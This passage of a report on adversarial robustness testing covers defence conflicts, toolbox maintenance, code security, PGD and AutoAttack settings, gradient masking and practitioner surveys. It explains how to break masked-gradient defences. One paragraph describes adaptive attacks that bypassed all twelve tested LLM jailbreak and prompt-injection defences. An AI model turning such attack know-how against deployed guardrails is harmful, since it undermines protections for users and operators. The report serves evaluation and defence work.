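where m is some measure, such as robust accuracy. It ignores changes below 2%, calls those between 2% and 5% moderate and those above 5% severe. It then looks for the smallest combination that shows the change. If A, B and C together lower robust accuracy, but A and B alone already do so, C isn't to blame.

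Sharma and colleagues compared 15 pairs of defences with earlier research and found conflicts in eight. Some of the pairs below come from that comparison, and others are new:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training and a watermark in the training data | Conflict |
| Backdoor removal after training and a watermark in the training data | Conflict |
| Adversarial training and backdoor removal after training | Conflict |
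| Adversarial training and outlier removal before training | Both measures improve by more than 5% |
| Outlier removal and a watermark, both before training | No notable change |
| Differentially private training and backdoor removal | No conflict |

Backdoor removal conflicts with watermarking in this experiment because the watermark is itself a BadNets backdoor, which the owner plants deliberately. Anyone who later finds a suspicious copy of the model can test it with the secret patch. But a program that removes backdoors can't distinguish the owner's backdoor from an attacker's.

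Removing outliers before adding the watermark, rather than after, made watermark detection much better, but only when adversarial training or backdoor removal followed. This is plausibly because the outlier filter, when it runs second, throws away some of the marked images.

Defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations, so later defences may be easier to combine. But "interference" includes improvements, so the share of combinations that did harm may be lower. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the stage matters, because adversarial training combines well with outlier removal before training and badly with backdoor removal after it. However, outlier removal and backdoor removal are quite different methods, so the difference could be due to the method rather than the stage.

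Predicting conflicts without an experiment is hard. Duddu and colleagues devised a way to do it and predicted that adversarial training and backdoor removal would be compatible, but their own experiments showed a conflict, as did Landseer's. Landseer's results differ from theirs on other pairs, such as adversarial training and explanation methods, possibly because the two groups used different explanation methods, datasets and networks.

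All of Landseer's results come from one small network, ResNet-20, and one dataset, CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Landseer measures robustness on a set of adversarial examples, and an attacker who knew about both defences might do better against the pair. The private training also used a privacy ε of 50, which allows one person's record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e⁵⁰, about 5 followed by 21 zeros, so the guarantee is practically meaningless. A useful privacy setting would need more noise and would probably cause more conflicts. The engineer therefore can't pick a combination from these tables, but has good reason to test any combination as a whole.

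### How long toolboxes stay active

People expect a toolbox to last longer than a paper's repository. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*. They started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison, searched GitHub with 43 terms and examined 334 more candidates by hand. After excluding code that only reproduced one paper, they had 28 reusable tools, most of them from universities.

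A tool counted as active if its main branch had received at least one *commit* (a recorded change) in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active and 22 were inactive. The owner of the remaining tool, PromptBench, had archived its repository, making it read-only.

The active tools were ART, SecML-Torch, secml-malware, LLMart and ASTRA-RL. LLMart is for language models, and ASTRA-RL had existed for less than two years. SecML-Torch and secml-malware come from the same laboratory in Cagliari, so much of the continuing work on toolboxes for conventional models depends on very few groups. Most of the other well-known toolboxes were inactive:

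| Toolbox | First commit | Latest commit | Status | New GitHub stars in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 2017 | 2025 | Active | 837 |
| SecML-Torch | 2023 | 2025 | Active | 69 |
| TextAttack | 2019 | 2025 | Inactive | 332 |
| DeepRobust | 2019 | 2025 | Inactive | 80 |
| Foolbox | 2017 | 2024 | Inactive | 151 |
| CleverHans | 2016 | 2023 | Inactive | 221 |
| Torchattacks | 2019 | 2023 | Inactive | 220 |

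GitHub stars are a poor guide to whether a tool is maintained. CleverHans has more than 6,400 stars, the most of any tool in the study. It gained three times as many stars in 2025 as SecML-Torch, although its developers had not updated it since 2023.

The choice of 180 days affects the count considerably. The period began on 25 July 2025, so a tool last changed that June counted as inactive. Six of the 22 inactive tools had received a commit earlier in 2025. If any commit since the start of 2025 had been enough, 11 of the 28 tools would have counted as active, which is still a minority.

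### The survival estimate

Owotogbe and colleagues also estimated how long a tool stays active, counting from its first commit. Averaging the 22 finished lifetimes would be misleading, because it would leave out tools such as ART that are still going. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all ages tᵢ ≤ t.

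Here S(t) is the estimated probability that a tool is still active at age t, dᵢ is the number of tools that became inactive at age tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still active and under observation just before that age.

In an example with four tools, three become inactive at ages 2, 3 and 5 years, and one is still active at age 4. At age 2, one of the four stops, so S, the estimated share still active, falls to 3/4. At age 3, one of the remaining three stops, so S falls to 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. The median lifetime is therefore three years. The active tool counts as a survivor up to age 4, then drops out of the calculation without counting as a failure.

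For the 27 unarchived tools, the median was 3.39 years. The estimated chance of still being active was 92% after one year and 30% after five. Estimates for later ages are uncertain because few tools were that old.

The paper's introduction and conclusion both give a median of 3.39 years, so that is the main result. Another passage gives a median of 2.89 years, with 86% of tools active after one year and 26% after five. The main analysis counts a tool as active until 180 days after its last commit. The lower figures probably count it as active only until the last commit, which would explain why the medians differ by almost exactly 180 days.

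The GitHub search took only the top ten results for each term and ranked repositories by stars, so it favoured better-known tools, and typical tools may do worse than those it found. The road-sign classifier might stay in use for ten years or more, and the tool that tested it would probably become inactive long before then.

### Why an inactive toolbox may still work

The 180-day rule detects changes, but some software doesn't need any. The PGD algorithm hasn't changed since 2017, and altering the attacks in AutoAttack would make new scores incomparable with old ones. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that developers may also work in other branches or on private copies, which their method doesn't detect. They use "inactive" to mean only that a project has no recent commits, not that it was abandoned.

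Older tools can run into problems when the software they depend on changes. The researchers searched the tools' issues and proposed changes for maintenance-related words and found many about programming interfaces, deprecated functions and compatibility with older versions. New versions of PyTorch or Python create this work even if the attacks stay the same. An inactive toolbox also doesn't add new attacks, so an engineer who relies on it may miss one that would break the model.

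An engineer can check compatibility in an afternoon by installing the tool and attacking a public model whose robust accuracy is known. If the score matches, the date of the last commit matters little for now. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact version and preserving the full software environment, so that the engineer can repeat the test even if the repository later stops working with current libraries.

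Active projects can still be slow to resolve issues. ART's developers took an average of 173 days to close each of 903 issues, longer than the average for Foolbox, which is inactive. ART is much larger and receives many more requests, but an engineer with a deadline can't count on a quick answer.

### Whether the code is safe to run

Code that runs can still put its user's machine at risk. During their 2025 study, Olszewski and colleagues found a repository that switches off address space layout randomisation, a protection that makes memory attacks harder by loading programs at unpredictable addresses. The code never switches it back on, and the readme doesn't mention the change. The researchers emailed the authors twice and got no reply.

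Rani and Rossow ran two kinds of scan on their 1,388 artifacts and found ten plausible risks among the 250 warnings they checked by hand. Semgrep, which searches the code itself for risky patterns, produced 75,851 warnings in 1,001 artifacts. Trivy, which compares the artifacts' libraries with public lists of known flaws, produced 56,580 warnings in 605 artifacts and rated nearly half of them high or critical.

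Those ratings describe how serious the flaw is in general, but the artifact may never use the faulty part of the library. Likewise, a warning about code may point to something that is harmless in that program. In one case the scanner flagged a program for downloading from a variable address, which would be dangerous if a stranger could choose the address. Rani and Rossow found that every address came from a fixed list inside the program, so they marked the warning as a false alarm.

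Many repositories contain scripts that GitHub runs automatically, and these often load a component written by someone else. If a script refers to the component by a label such as "main", whoever controls the component can change the code that the script loads. The risk depends on where the script runs and what it can access. One artifact loads a component this way in a job that has just written code-signing keys to disk. If an attacker took over the component, their code would have access to the keys on the next run. Another artifact has the same kind of reference, but its script runs only in the original project's repository, so someone who copies the code never triggers it.

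The Trivy warnings also show that keeping old code running can conflict with keeping it secure. Olszewski and colleagues want authors to record the exact version of every library so that the code keeps running. But code tied to a library version from 2023 keeps that version's flaws, and the list of known flaws grows every year. One artifact that Rani and Rossow describe specifies version 2.2.1 of urllib3, a library for web requests, in which a small compressed file can expand until it exhausts the computer's memory. The artifact's program downloads images from any address it is given, so an attacker could plausibly exploit this flaw. A container keeps old code working, and it also limits the damage from an attack if it has no access to the firm's files and passwords. Code that the engineer builds into a permanent test system needs newer libraries and therefore maintenance.

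Checking every warning by hand would take far too long, so Rani and Rossow built SAFE, a program that uses a language model to explore the repository and sort the warnings. With Claude Sonnet 5, SAFE agreed with the researchers 94% of the time on whether a warning was a false alarm, but it found only four of the ten plausible risks, the rare cases that matter most. With GPT-5.6, it found nine but wrongly flagged about six other warnings.

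GPT-5.6's mistakes are safer for someone deciding whether to run a stranger's code, because reading six extra warnings takes little effort, while missing six real risks could do a lot of harm. GPT-5.6 cost about 19 cents per warning, or roughly $18 for an artifact with the average number of warnings. Ten risks are too few to show how either model would do on other code. SAFE can sort only what the scanners report, so it would miss a script that switches off a memory protection unless one of the scanners has a rule for it.

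## What must a user know to get a result that can be trusted?

A user must know enough to tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the attack went wrong, since the program prints the same high score in both cases. When an attack succeeds, the altered image proves the model's weakness even if the user didn't understand every setting.

The security engineer Johann Rehberger first tried ART in 2020 and described the experience in the *Machine Learning Attack Series* on his blog, Embrace The Red. He had a classifier that recognises huskies, and wanted it to mistake a picture of a toy rabbit for one. He wrapped the model, specified that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ran the fast gradient sign method, allowing it to change each value by up to 0.04, or about 10 brightness steps out of 255. The model's husky score for the rabbit rose from 0.2% to 66%. He had to switch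 off a TensorFlow feature called eager execution, and he admits that he had not fully grasped what the target label did, since the attack worked whatever value he gave it. He still found ART much simpler than the code he had written by hand for earlier attacks.

Rehberger did not understand the label, but this caused him no trouble because the picture worked. If the score had stayed at 0.2%, he would have had to find out whether the label, the TensorFlow setting or the model was responsible. He also needed only one success on one picture, while the road-sign engineer wants to tell a customer how often attacks fail.

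### The settings of one test

Suppose the engineer runs projected gradient descent on 1,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels. The full procedure, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, is

x₀ = x + random noise of at most ε per pixel,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), repeated n times,

where y is the correct label. Take one pixel with a brightness of 100, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The pixel may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Say the random noise starts it at 95, and the gradient keeps pointing towards brighter values. After seven steps it reaches 109, and the projection Π pulls it back to 108. The same thing happens to every other pixel at once.

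The choice of norm affects each step of the attack as well as the limit on the total change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every pixel moves by the full step size, even if its gradient is tiny, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Under ℓ2, all pixels share one limit, so the attack follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and changes the image most where the gradient is largest. Budgets under different norms are therefore not comparable. In a 64 × 64 colour image, which has 12,288 values, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets the attacker shift every value by about 1.2 brightness levels, or a single value by 127.

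Researchers mostly set the size of the budget by convention. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses 8/255 for small photographs and 4/255 for the larger ones in the ImageNet collection. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that such budgets should be small enough to leave the correct label unchanged. The ranking has no budget for road signs, so the engineer has to look at some altered images and check that a person can still read them.

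The step size and number of steps have to suit the budget. With a budget of 8/255, 100 steps of 2/255 let a pixel move 200/255 in total, 25 times the budget, which leaves plenty of room to change direction. Steps of 16/255 move a pixel from one edge of its permitted range to the other, so the attack can't settle on any value in between.

Running an attack for too few steps can make a useless defence look good. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined a defence that combines several networks. Its developers had tested it with ten steps of the PGD attack. On 100 images, its robust accuracy was 48% after ten steps and 0% after 100 steps.

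A restart repeats the attack from a different random point, and an image counts as robust only if every run fails. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar, so on a well-behaved network the first few runs find most of the successful attacks that more runs would find. Restarts also take a lot of computation, since ten runs of 100 steps on 1,000 images require a million gradient computations.

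The remaining choice is the loss, which is easy to overlook because the usual one, *cross-entropy*, is also the one most networks train with. It depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and it can stop working when the model is very confident. Suppose a network's raw scores for an image are 30 for "stop", 10 for "yield" and 5 for "no entry". The probability of "yield" is then about two in a billion. Multiplying all the network's scores by ten doesn't change how it classifies any image, but lowers the probability of "yield" to about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so PGD stays where it started.

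Croce and Hein designed a loss that avoids this, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, DLR is −(30 − 10)/(30 − 5) = −0.8, and multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it at −0.8. On one published model, robust accuracy was 79.7% under an attack that used cross-entropy and 44.5% under one that used DLR.

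### Errors that raise no alarm

According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), robustness tests are particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and the details of its code. Two of the faulty tests below contain the unit mistakes that are easy to make in ART. In each test, the engineer intends a budget of 8 brightness steps, and the program finishes and prints a score.

| What the engineer does | Arithmetic | Largest real change, in brightness steps |
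|---|---|---|
| Correct test: pixels from 0 to 1, 100 steps of 2/255 | Budget of 8/255 × 255 | 8 |
| Applies 8/255 to pixels that run from 0 to 255 | 8/255 ≈ 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Applies 8/255 after dividing the pixels by a standard deviation of 0.25 | 8/255 × 0.25 = 2/255 | 2 |
| Takes three steps of 1/255 from the original image | 3 × 1/255 = 3/255 | 3 |

A change of 0.03 disappears if the engineer saves the picture as an ordinary image file, because the file rounds each value to a whole number. The other two errors are more dangerous because the attack partly works, which makes the result believable. If the model's robust accuracy is 70% at a budget of 2 and 20% at a budget of 8, the engineer who forgot about the standard deviation reports 70% instead of 20%.

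Mistakes that make an attack too strong are easier to notice than those that make it too weak, because a good score gives an engineer much less reason to check the settings than a bad one. For example, if the engineer sets the limit on pixel changes to 8 instead of 8/255 for pixels that run from 0 to 1, the attack can turn the image into anything, accuracy drops to zero and the engineer looks for the cause.

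The engineer can catch all three errors by converting the altered images back to brightness steps and checking that the largest difference from the originals is 8 or very close to it. But the check would miss an attack that starts from random noise and takes only three tiny steps, because the noise alone changes some pixels by almost 8.

Mistakes can also come from the toolbox itself. In 2021, Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD attack in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model and the last one didn't. When they repeated the original test of the k-Winners-Take-All defence, the attack found and then discarded a working adversarial example for 23% of the images. A user of a current version would have to check whether this still happens.

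### Gradient masking

Even a correct gradient-based attack with sensible settings fails if the model's gradient doesn't point towards adversarial examples, a problem researchers call *gradient masking*. The model can still be as easy to fool as any other, but the attack won't find the inputs that fool it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes of obfuscated gradients. Some defences include an operation that has no useful gradient, such as compressing the image as a JPEG before the model sees it. Others add randomness, so the gradient points in a different direction each time it is computed. A third group passes the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

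Each of these problems has a standard workaround. For JPEG compression, the attacker runs the whole system forwards as usual but computes the gradient as if the compression had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps. Pintor and colleagues tried this on a defence of this kind and reduced its robust accuracy to about 1%, from the 74% measured with adversarial examples made for the unprotected model. The attacker can handle randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and very deep computation by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through all the rounds.

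Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats one with many steps | More steps should allow a better search |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows |
| An attack with no budget limit still fails on some images | The attacker could replace the whole picture |
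| Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | Following the gradient should be much better than guessing |
| A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | Every change allowed before is still allowed |

These signs of gradient masking are easy to check, and some researchers began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that some cases of masking don't show these signs, particularly among defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had already said that their list of signs might be incomplete.

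Masking can also happen by accident. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey that comes with a testing program, describes work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, produced a model with masked gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates. The road-sign engineer could therefore have this problem without having installed any obvious trick.

### Why a defence needs its own attack

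Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Their attack reduced thermometer encoding, which ART includes, to 0% robust accuracy. The two defences that didn't mask their gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

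By 2020, nearly all new defences came with a test against an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all 13 of the defences they chose from leading conferences. They picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail. But the developers of these defences were specialists, and most had tried to attack their own work properly.

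A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without asking how the new defence differed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried. They read the paper and the code, guessed which part of the defence was stopping the attack, wrote a loss that targeted that part, and used what they learned to try again. No single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, and they concluded that nobody can automate this process.

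The same thing has since happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, usually after trying a fixed set of known prompts or a general-purpose attack with little computing power. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and searched for longer, they bypassed all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time. They also held a competition with over 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed prompts had all failed. A clean scan with a fixed list of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail works, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

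Adversarial training still works for images. Besides the loss of ordinary accuracy, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists two drawbacks: the method is harder to apply to larger models, and its protection doesn't carry over from one threat model to another. Some defences come with a mathematical proof, but the proof typically covers only changes too small for a person to notice.

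### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for testing defences in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it as advising testers to use adaptive attacks, try several different kinds, and check that each attack has stopped improving. Croce and Hein noticed that researchers who tried to follow the checklist could still make mistakes, so they built AutoAttack so that users would choose only the norm and the budget.

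Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other the DLR loss. Auto-PGD starts with a step twice the size of the largest change allowed. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best image so far. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that fools the model. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradient, so gradient masking doesn't affect it.

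AutoAttack runs the four in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before. Scoring each image by the worst case matters, as the results for one published defence show:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 59.1% |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | 33.6% |
| FAB | 31.2% |
| Square Attack | 64.2% |
| All four combined | 29.4% |

The defence's developers had reported 58.6%. An engineer who ran only the first attack would have got almost the same figure. The combined score is lower than the score for any single attack because the attacks succeed on different images.

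Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose output involves no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack that needed far more computation. These results are strong evidence that a fixed set of varied attacks does better than most researchers do by hand, but Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack only as the minimum test for a new defence.

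RobustBench runs AutoAttack on models that researchers submit, and ranks them. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but notes that it lists no ordinary models for comparison, so readers can't see how much ordinary accuracy is lost in making a model robust. RobustBench also excludes three kinds of model that AutoAttack can't test reliably: those whose gradient is mostly zero, those that behave randomly, and those that run their own optimisation on each image. If the engineer's model is one of these, AutoAttack will print a warning but still produce a number.

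### Where the standard test falls short

AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness when the model meets all of these rules. The k-Winners-Take-All defense had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, mostly because of Square Attack, which outperformed the gradient attacks by more than ten points, one of the five signs of masking. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now warns the user whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points.

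A newer defence, studied in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), exploits the way AutoAttack defines success by giving every class a dummy partner. A road-sign model, for example, would have outputs for "stop" and "dummy stop", and training would steer adversarial examples of stop signs towards "dummy stop". The finished system treats both as "stop". AutoAttack counts an attack as successful when any other output beats "stop", and "dummy stop" is the easiest to reach, so the system can still read the sign correctly after a "successful" attack. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that pushes the image away from both outputs. On small photographs with a budget of 8/255, it lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 58.6% to 29.5%.

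Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticise the use of a single budget. When they changed the budget, all ten ImageNet models they compared moved by at least two places in the ranking. They also object that AutoAttack doesn't show how close its score is to the worst case. Their alternative selects from a large pool of attacks that look for the smallest successful change, and gives a score for every budget. With 4,000 queries to the model per image, their selection matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences under the ℓ2 norm, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under ℓ∞ it did so on at most ten of the 13. The selected attacks are still general ones, so a defence with an unusual design could presumably make this score misleading too.

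RobustBench results have another limit when applied to road signs. The benchmark tests small changes spread over the whole image, and Scionis and colleagues point out that a model can resist those but be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who built RobustBench, caution that a good result doesn't guarantee that a model is safe in real use.

### One attack, different code

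*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 attacks by running them on the same models, in 102 versions from six libraries and the attacks' original developers. Each version could make at most 2,000 queries per image.

They score each version by its *optimality*. For every image, they record the smallest successful change that any attack found, then plot accuracy against budget to show the best that all the attacks can do together. If the attacks together reduce the area under the curve by 10, and one attack alone reduces it by 9, that attack's optimality is 90%.

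The same attack could score very differently depending on where the code came from:

| Auto-PGD | Version | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, ℓ1 | Original code | 90.9% |
| Small photographs, ℓ1 | ART | 26% |
| Small photographs, ℓ∞ | Original code | 97.5% |
| Small photographs, ℓ∞ | ART | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Original code | 39.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Adversarial Library | 97% |

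The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all the pixels. Cinà and colleagues traced ART's poor ℓ1 score to one default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points, while the original code uses one. To find the smallest successful change, the benchmark runs the attack at one budget after another, and ART's version used up its 2,000 queries before it reached the small budgets. An engineer who tests at a single budget, with no limit on queries, probably wouldn't have this problem, and the extra starts might help. The 26% score is therefore a reason to check ART's defaults rather than to avoid ART.

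An attack's original code isn't always a safer choice than a library's version. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code did far worse than the version in Adversarial Library. The researchers noticed that the original used cross-entropy loss by default, while the library used DLR loss. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with both losses.

They also found coding errors. For example, DeepFool in Torchattacks could stop with an error when an image had a particular label. Errors like this are a nuisance but do little harm, because the user can see that something is wrong. A poor default is more harmful because the tool still produces a score, so the user may not notice the problem.

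Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise practitioners to check an attack's code carefully before relying on it. They connect this to the EU's AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, because a certificate based on a weak attack could be worthless. Few engineers will read a library's source code, so it is more realistic to run the same attack from two libraries on a hundred images and investigate if the scores differ.

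### Automatic warnings

Pintor and colleagues wrote a program that watches an attack as it runs and raises six warnings:

| Warning | When it appears | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the troublesome part when computing the gradient |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more between almost identical images | Average over many random variations |
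| Silent success | An earlier image fooled the model but the last one doesn't | Keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | Take more steps, or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the defended one | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

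The fourth warning relies on a simple calculation. The program records the best loss so far at each step and computes

D = (improvement in the last 10 steps) / (improvement over the whole attack).

If 1% or more of the total improvement in the best loss comes in the last ten steps, the attack stopped too early. For example, if the best loss improves by 5 units in all and by 0.4 in the last ten steps, that share is 8%, and the engineer should let the attack run for longer.

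The researchers tried the program on seven defences, using 100 images for each. The original tests had given robust accuracies between 32% and 95%, and each set off at least one warning. After the researchers applied the remedies, no defence scored above 9%. They had chosen mostly defences that others had already broken, so the result shows that the warnings detect known mistakes but is weaker evidence that they detect new ones. Two tests that the researchers knew to be sound, one on an ordinary model and one on an adversarially trained model, set off no warnings.

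Pintor and colleagues then attacked ten images for each of six respected models, most of them from RobustBench, with no budget limit. On each model, the attacks failed on between two and all ten images. They conclude that the published scores for all six models are unreliable. That may be right, but they didn't show how far the scores would fall with a better attack, and for some models the drop could be small.

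Much of this criticism comes from one circle of researchers. Pintor, Demontis and Biggio, of the Cagliari laboratory behind SecML, helped to write *Indicators of Attack Failure*, *AttackBench* and *Adversarial Frontiers*, and two of the three papers present the group's own method as the better alternative. However, anyone can easily verify the specific faults by looking up ART's default number of restarts or counting the discarded images.

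### What a toolbox can decide

A toolbox could take over most of the settings in the PGD test. Auto-PGD already adjusts its own step size. A toolbox can also keep the best image, continue until the loss stops improving, and run several attacks and score the worst case. It can compare the pixel values it receives with the range the user declared, and report the largest actual change it made. These checks need little computation and would catch most of the silent errors above.

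Pintor and colleagues say that the remedies for the last two warnings, attacking the whole defence and choosing a better loss, are not easy to automate because both depend on how the defence works. The engineer can avoid much of this difficulty by using plain adversarial training, which many people have already attacked, instead of a new defence that only its developers have tested.

The engineer must also choose the threat model, and no warning appears if it is the wrong one. If the likely attacker is someone with a sticker, PGD at 8/255 is the wrong test, even if it is configured correctly. A test that lets the attacker change 5% of the pixels by any amount is closer, since a sticker of 14 × 14 pixels covers about that much of a 64 × 64 image. But it also lets the attacker scatter the changes over the whole image, which is impossible with a sticker. A patch attack fits, but the engineer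 still has to decide from which distances and angles, and in what light, the patch must work.

The engineer then has to decide what counts as a failure. Reading a stop sign as a speed limit could kill someone, while confusing two kinds of parking sign probably won't, yet robust accuracy counts both errors equally. The engineer also has to consider who can get hold of the model. If it runs inside cars that anyone can buy, a determined attacker could extract it and prepare the sticker at home with full access to the gradients, whereas an attacker may have to experiment on real signs and see what happens if the model runs only on the company's server.

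## What do practitioners know, and why do so few use these tools?

Many machine-learning practitioners have never heard of the attacks in these toolboxes, and very few seem to know that the toolboxes exist. The evidence is fairly consistent, though most dates from 2023 or earlier. It is less clear why so few practitioners use the tools. They may lack the expertise or the time, or nobody may have asked them to test anything. They may also have concluded, perhaps correctly, that no attacker would bother with their model.

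### Four early studies

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations about how they protect their models. At each one, the researchers, all from Microsoft, spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees and ten were in cybersecurity, so they should have been better prepared than most. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

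Many of the security analysts expected the algorithms in TensorFlow or PyTorch to resist attacks already. They were used to ordinary software, where a library from a large company has usually been through security testing. But a framework only trains the model and doesn't make it robust by default.

Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten answers were poisoning, six were model stealing, and only two were adversarial examples. The toolboxes have almost the opposite emphasis, since they mostly cover evasion.

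*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 83 practitioners online between July and October 2020. The survey described four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, and 24% of respondents had heard of none of them. About 65% called securing their models important or very important, but they knew no more than the others (the correlation was 0.07). Awareness wasn't greater among respondents with higher degrees either, but it correlated moderately with years of working with machine learning (0.36).

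Awareness was probably lower than the survey found, because the survey's introduction announced its subject and respondents were unpaid, so people with no interest in security had little reason to finish it. The paper's title comes from a comment by one respondent, who explained that the systems were for research and not for production. That respondent may not have needed to think about security.

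Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed fewer people in more depth for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. They asked 15 practitioners at European start-ups to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might strike. (They date the interviews to 2019 but say that the COVID-19 pandemic moved them online, so 2020 seems more likely.) Most participants had a doctorate and nearly all had studied machine learning, yet they knew few of the attacks well.

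The 15 practitioners interviewed often drifted from talking about attacks on models to talking about ordinary break-ins. One began by discussing evasion and ended by discussing who had the access keys. Another took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module, when the interviewers meant a pattern planted in training data. Eight of the 15 mentioned some measure that makes attacks on models harder, such as having a person check the data, but several had adopted it for other reasons and didn't think of it as a defence.

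Participants accepted threats such as stolen passwords as real but were much more sceptical about attacks on the model itself. Seven doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability, and four said that protecting against such attacks was someone else's job. Six described systems in which several models or pipelines work together. A toolbox that wraps one model at a time doesn't suit such systems very well.

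The largest of these studies, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), used a questionnaire to survey 139 practitioners, of whom 82% said they knew about machine learning, 34.5% about security and 28.7% about adversarial machine learning. The researchers recruited partly by messaging members of online communities, including ART's own, so the last figure is probably too high for the profession as a whole. Nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined to take part, some because they felt they knew too little. The workshop paper *Why do so?* reports on the same 139 people, so it shouldn't count as further evidence.

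Before naming any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked about the most pressing security challenges in respondents' work with AI. They classified 21 of the concerns as attacks on machine learning and 35 as ordinary security problems, such as access control. The largest group, 52, was about data, often too vaguely to classify further. The researchers then described individual attacks and asked why each was or wasn't relevant:

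| Attack | Most common reason for concern | Most common reason to dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | It matters in the respondent's application (10) | Outsiders can't reach the training data (14) |
| Evasion | The model would perform worse (11) | Outsiders can't reach the data the model receives (11) |
| Membership inference | It would be a data breach (21) | It doesn't fit the respondent's use of the model (10) |
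| Model stealing | The firm would lose intellectual property (8) | It doesn't fit the respondent's use of the model (13) |

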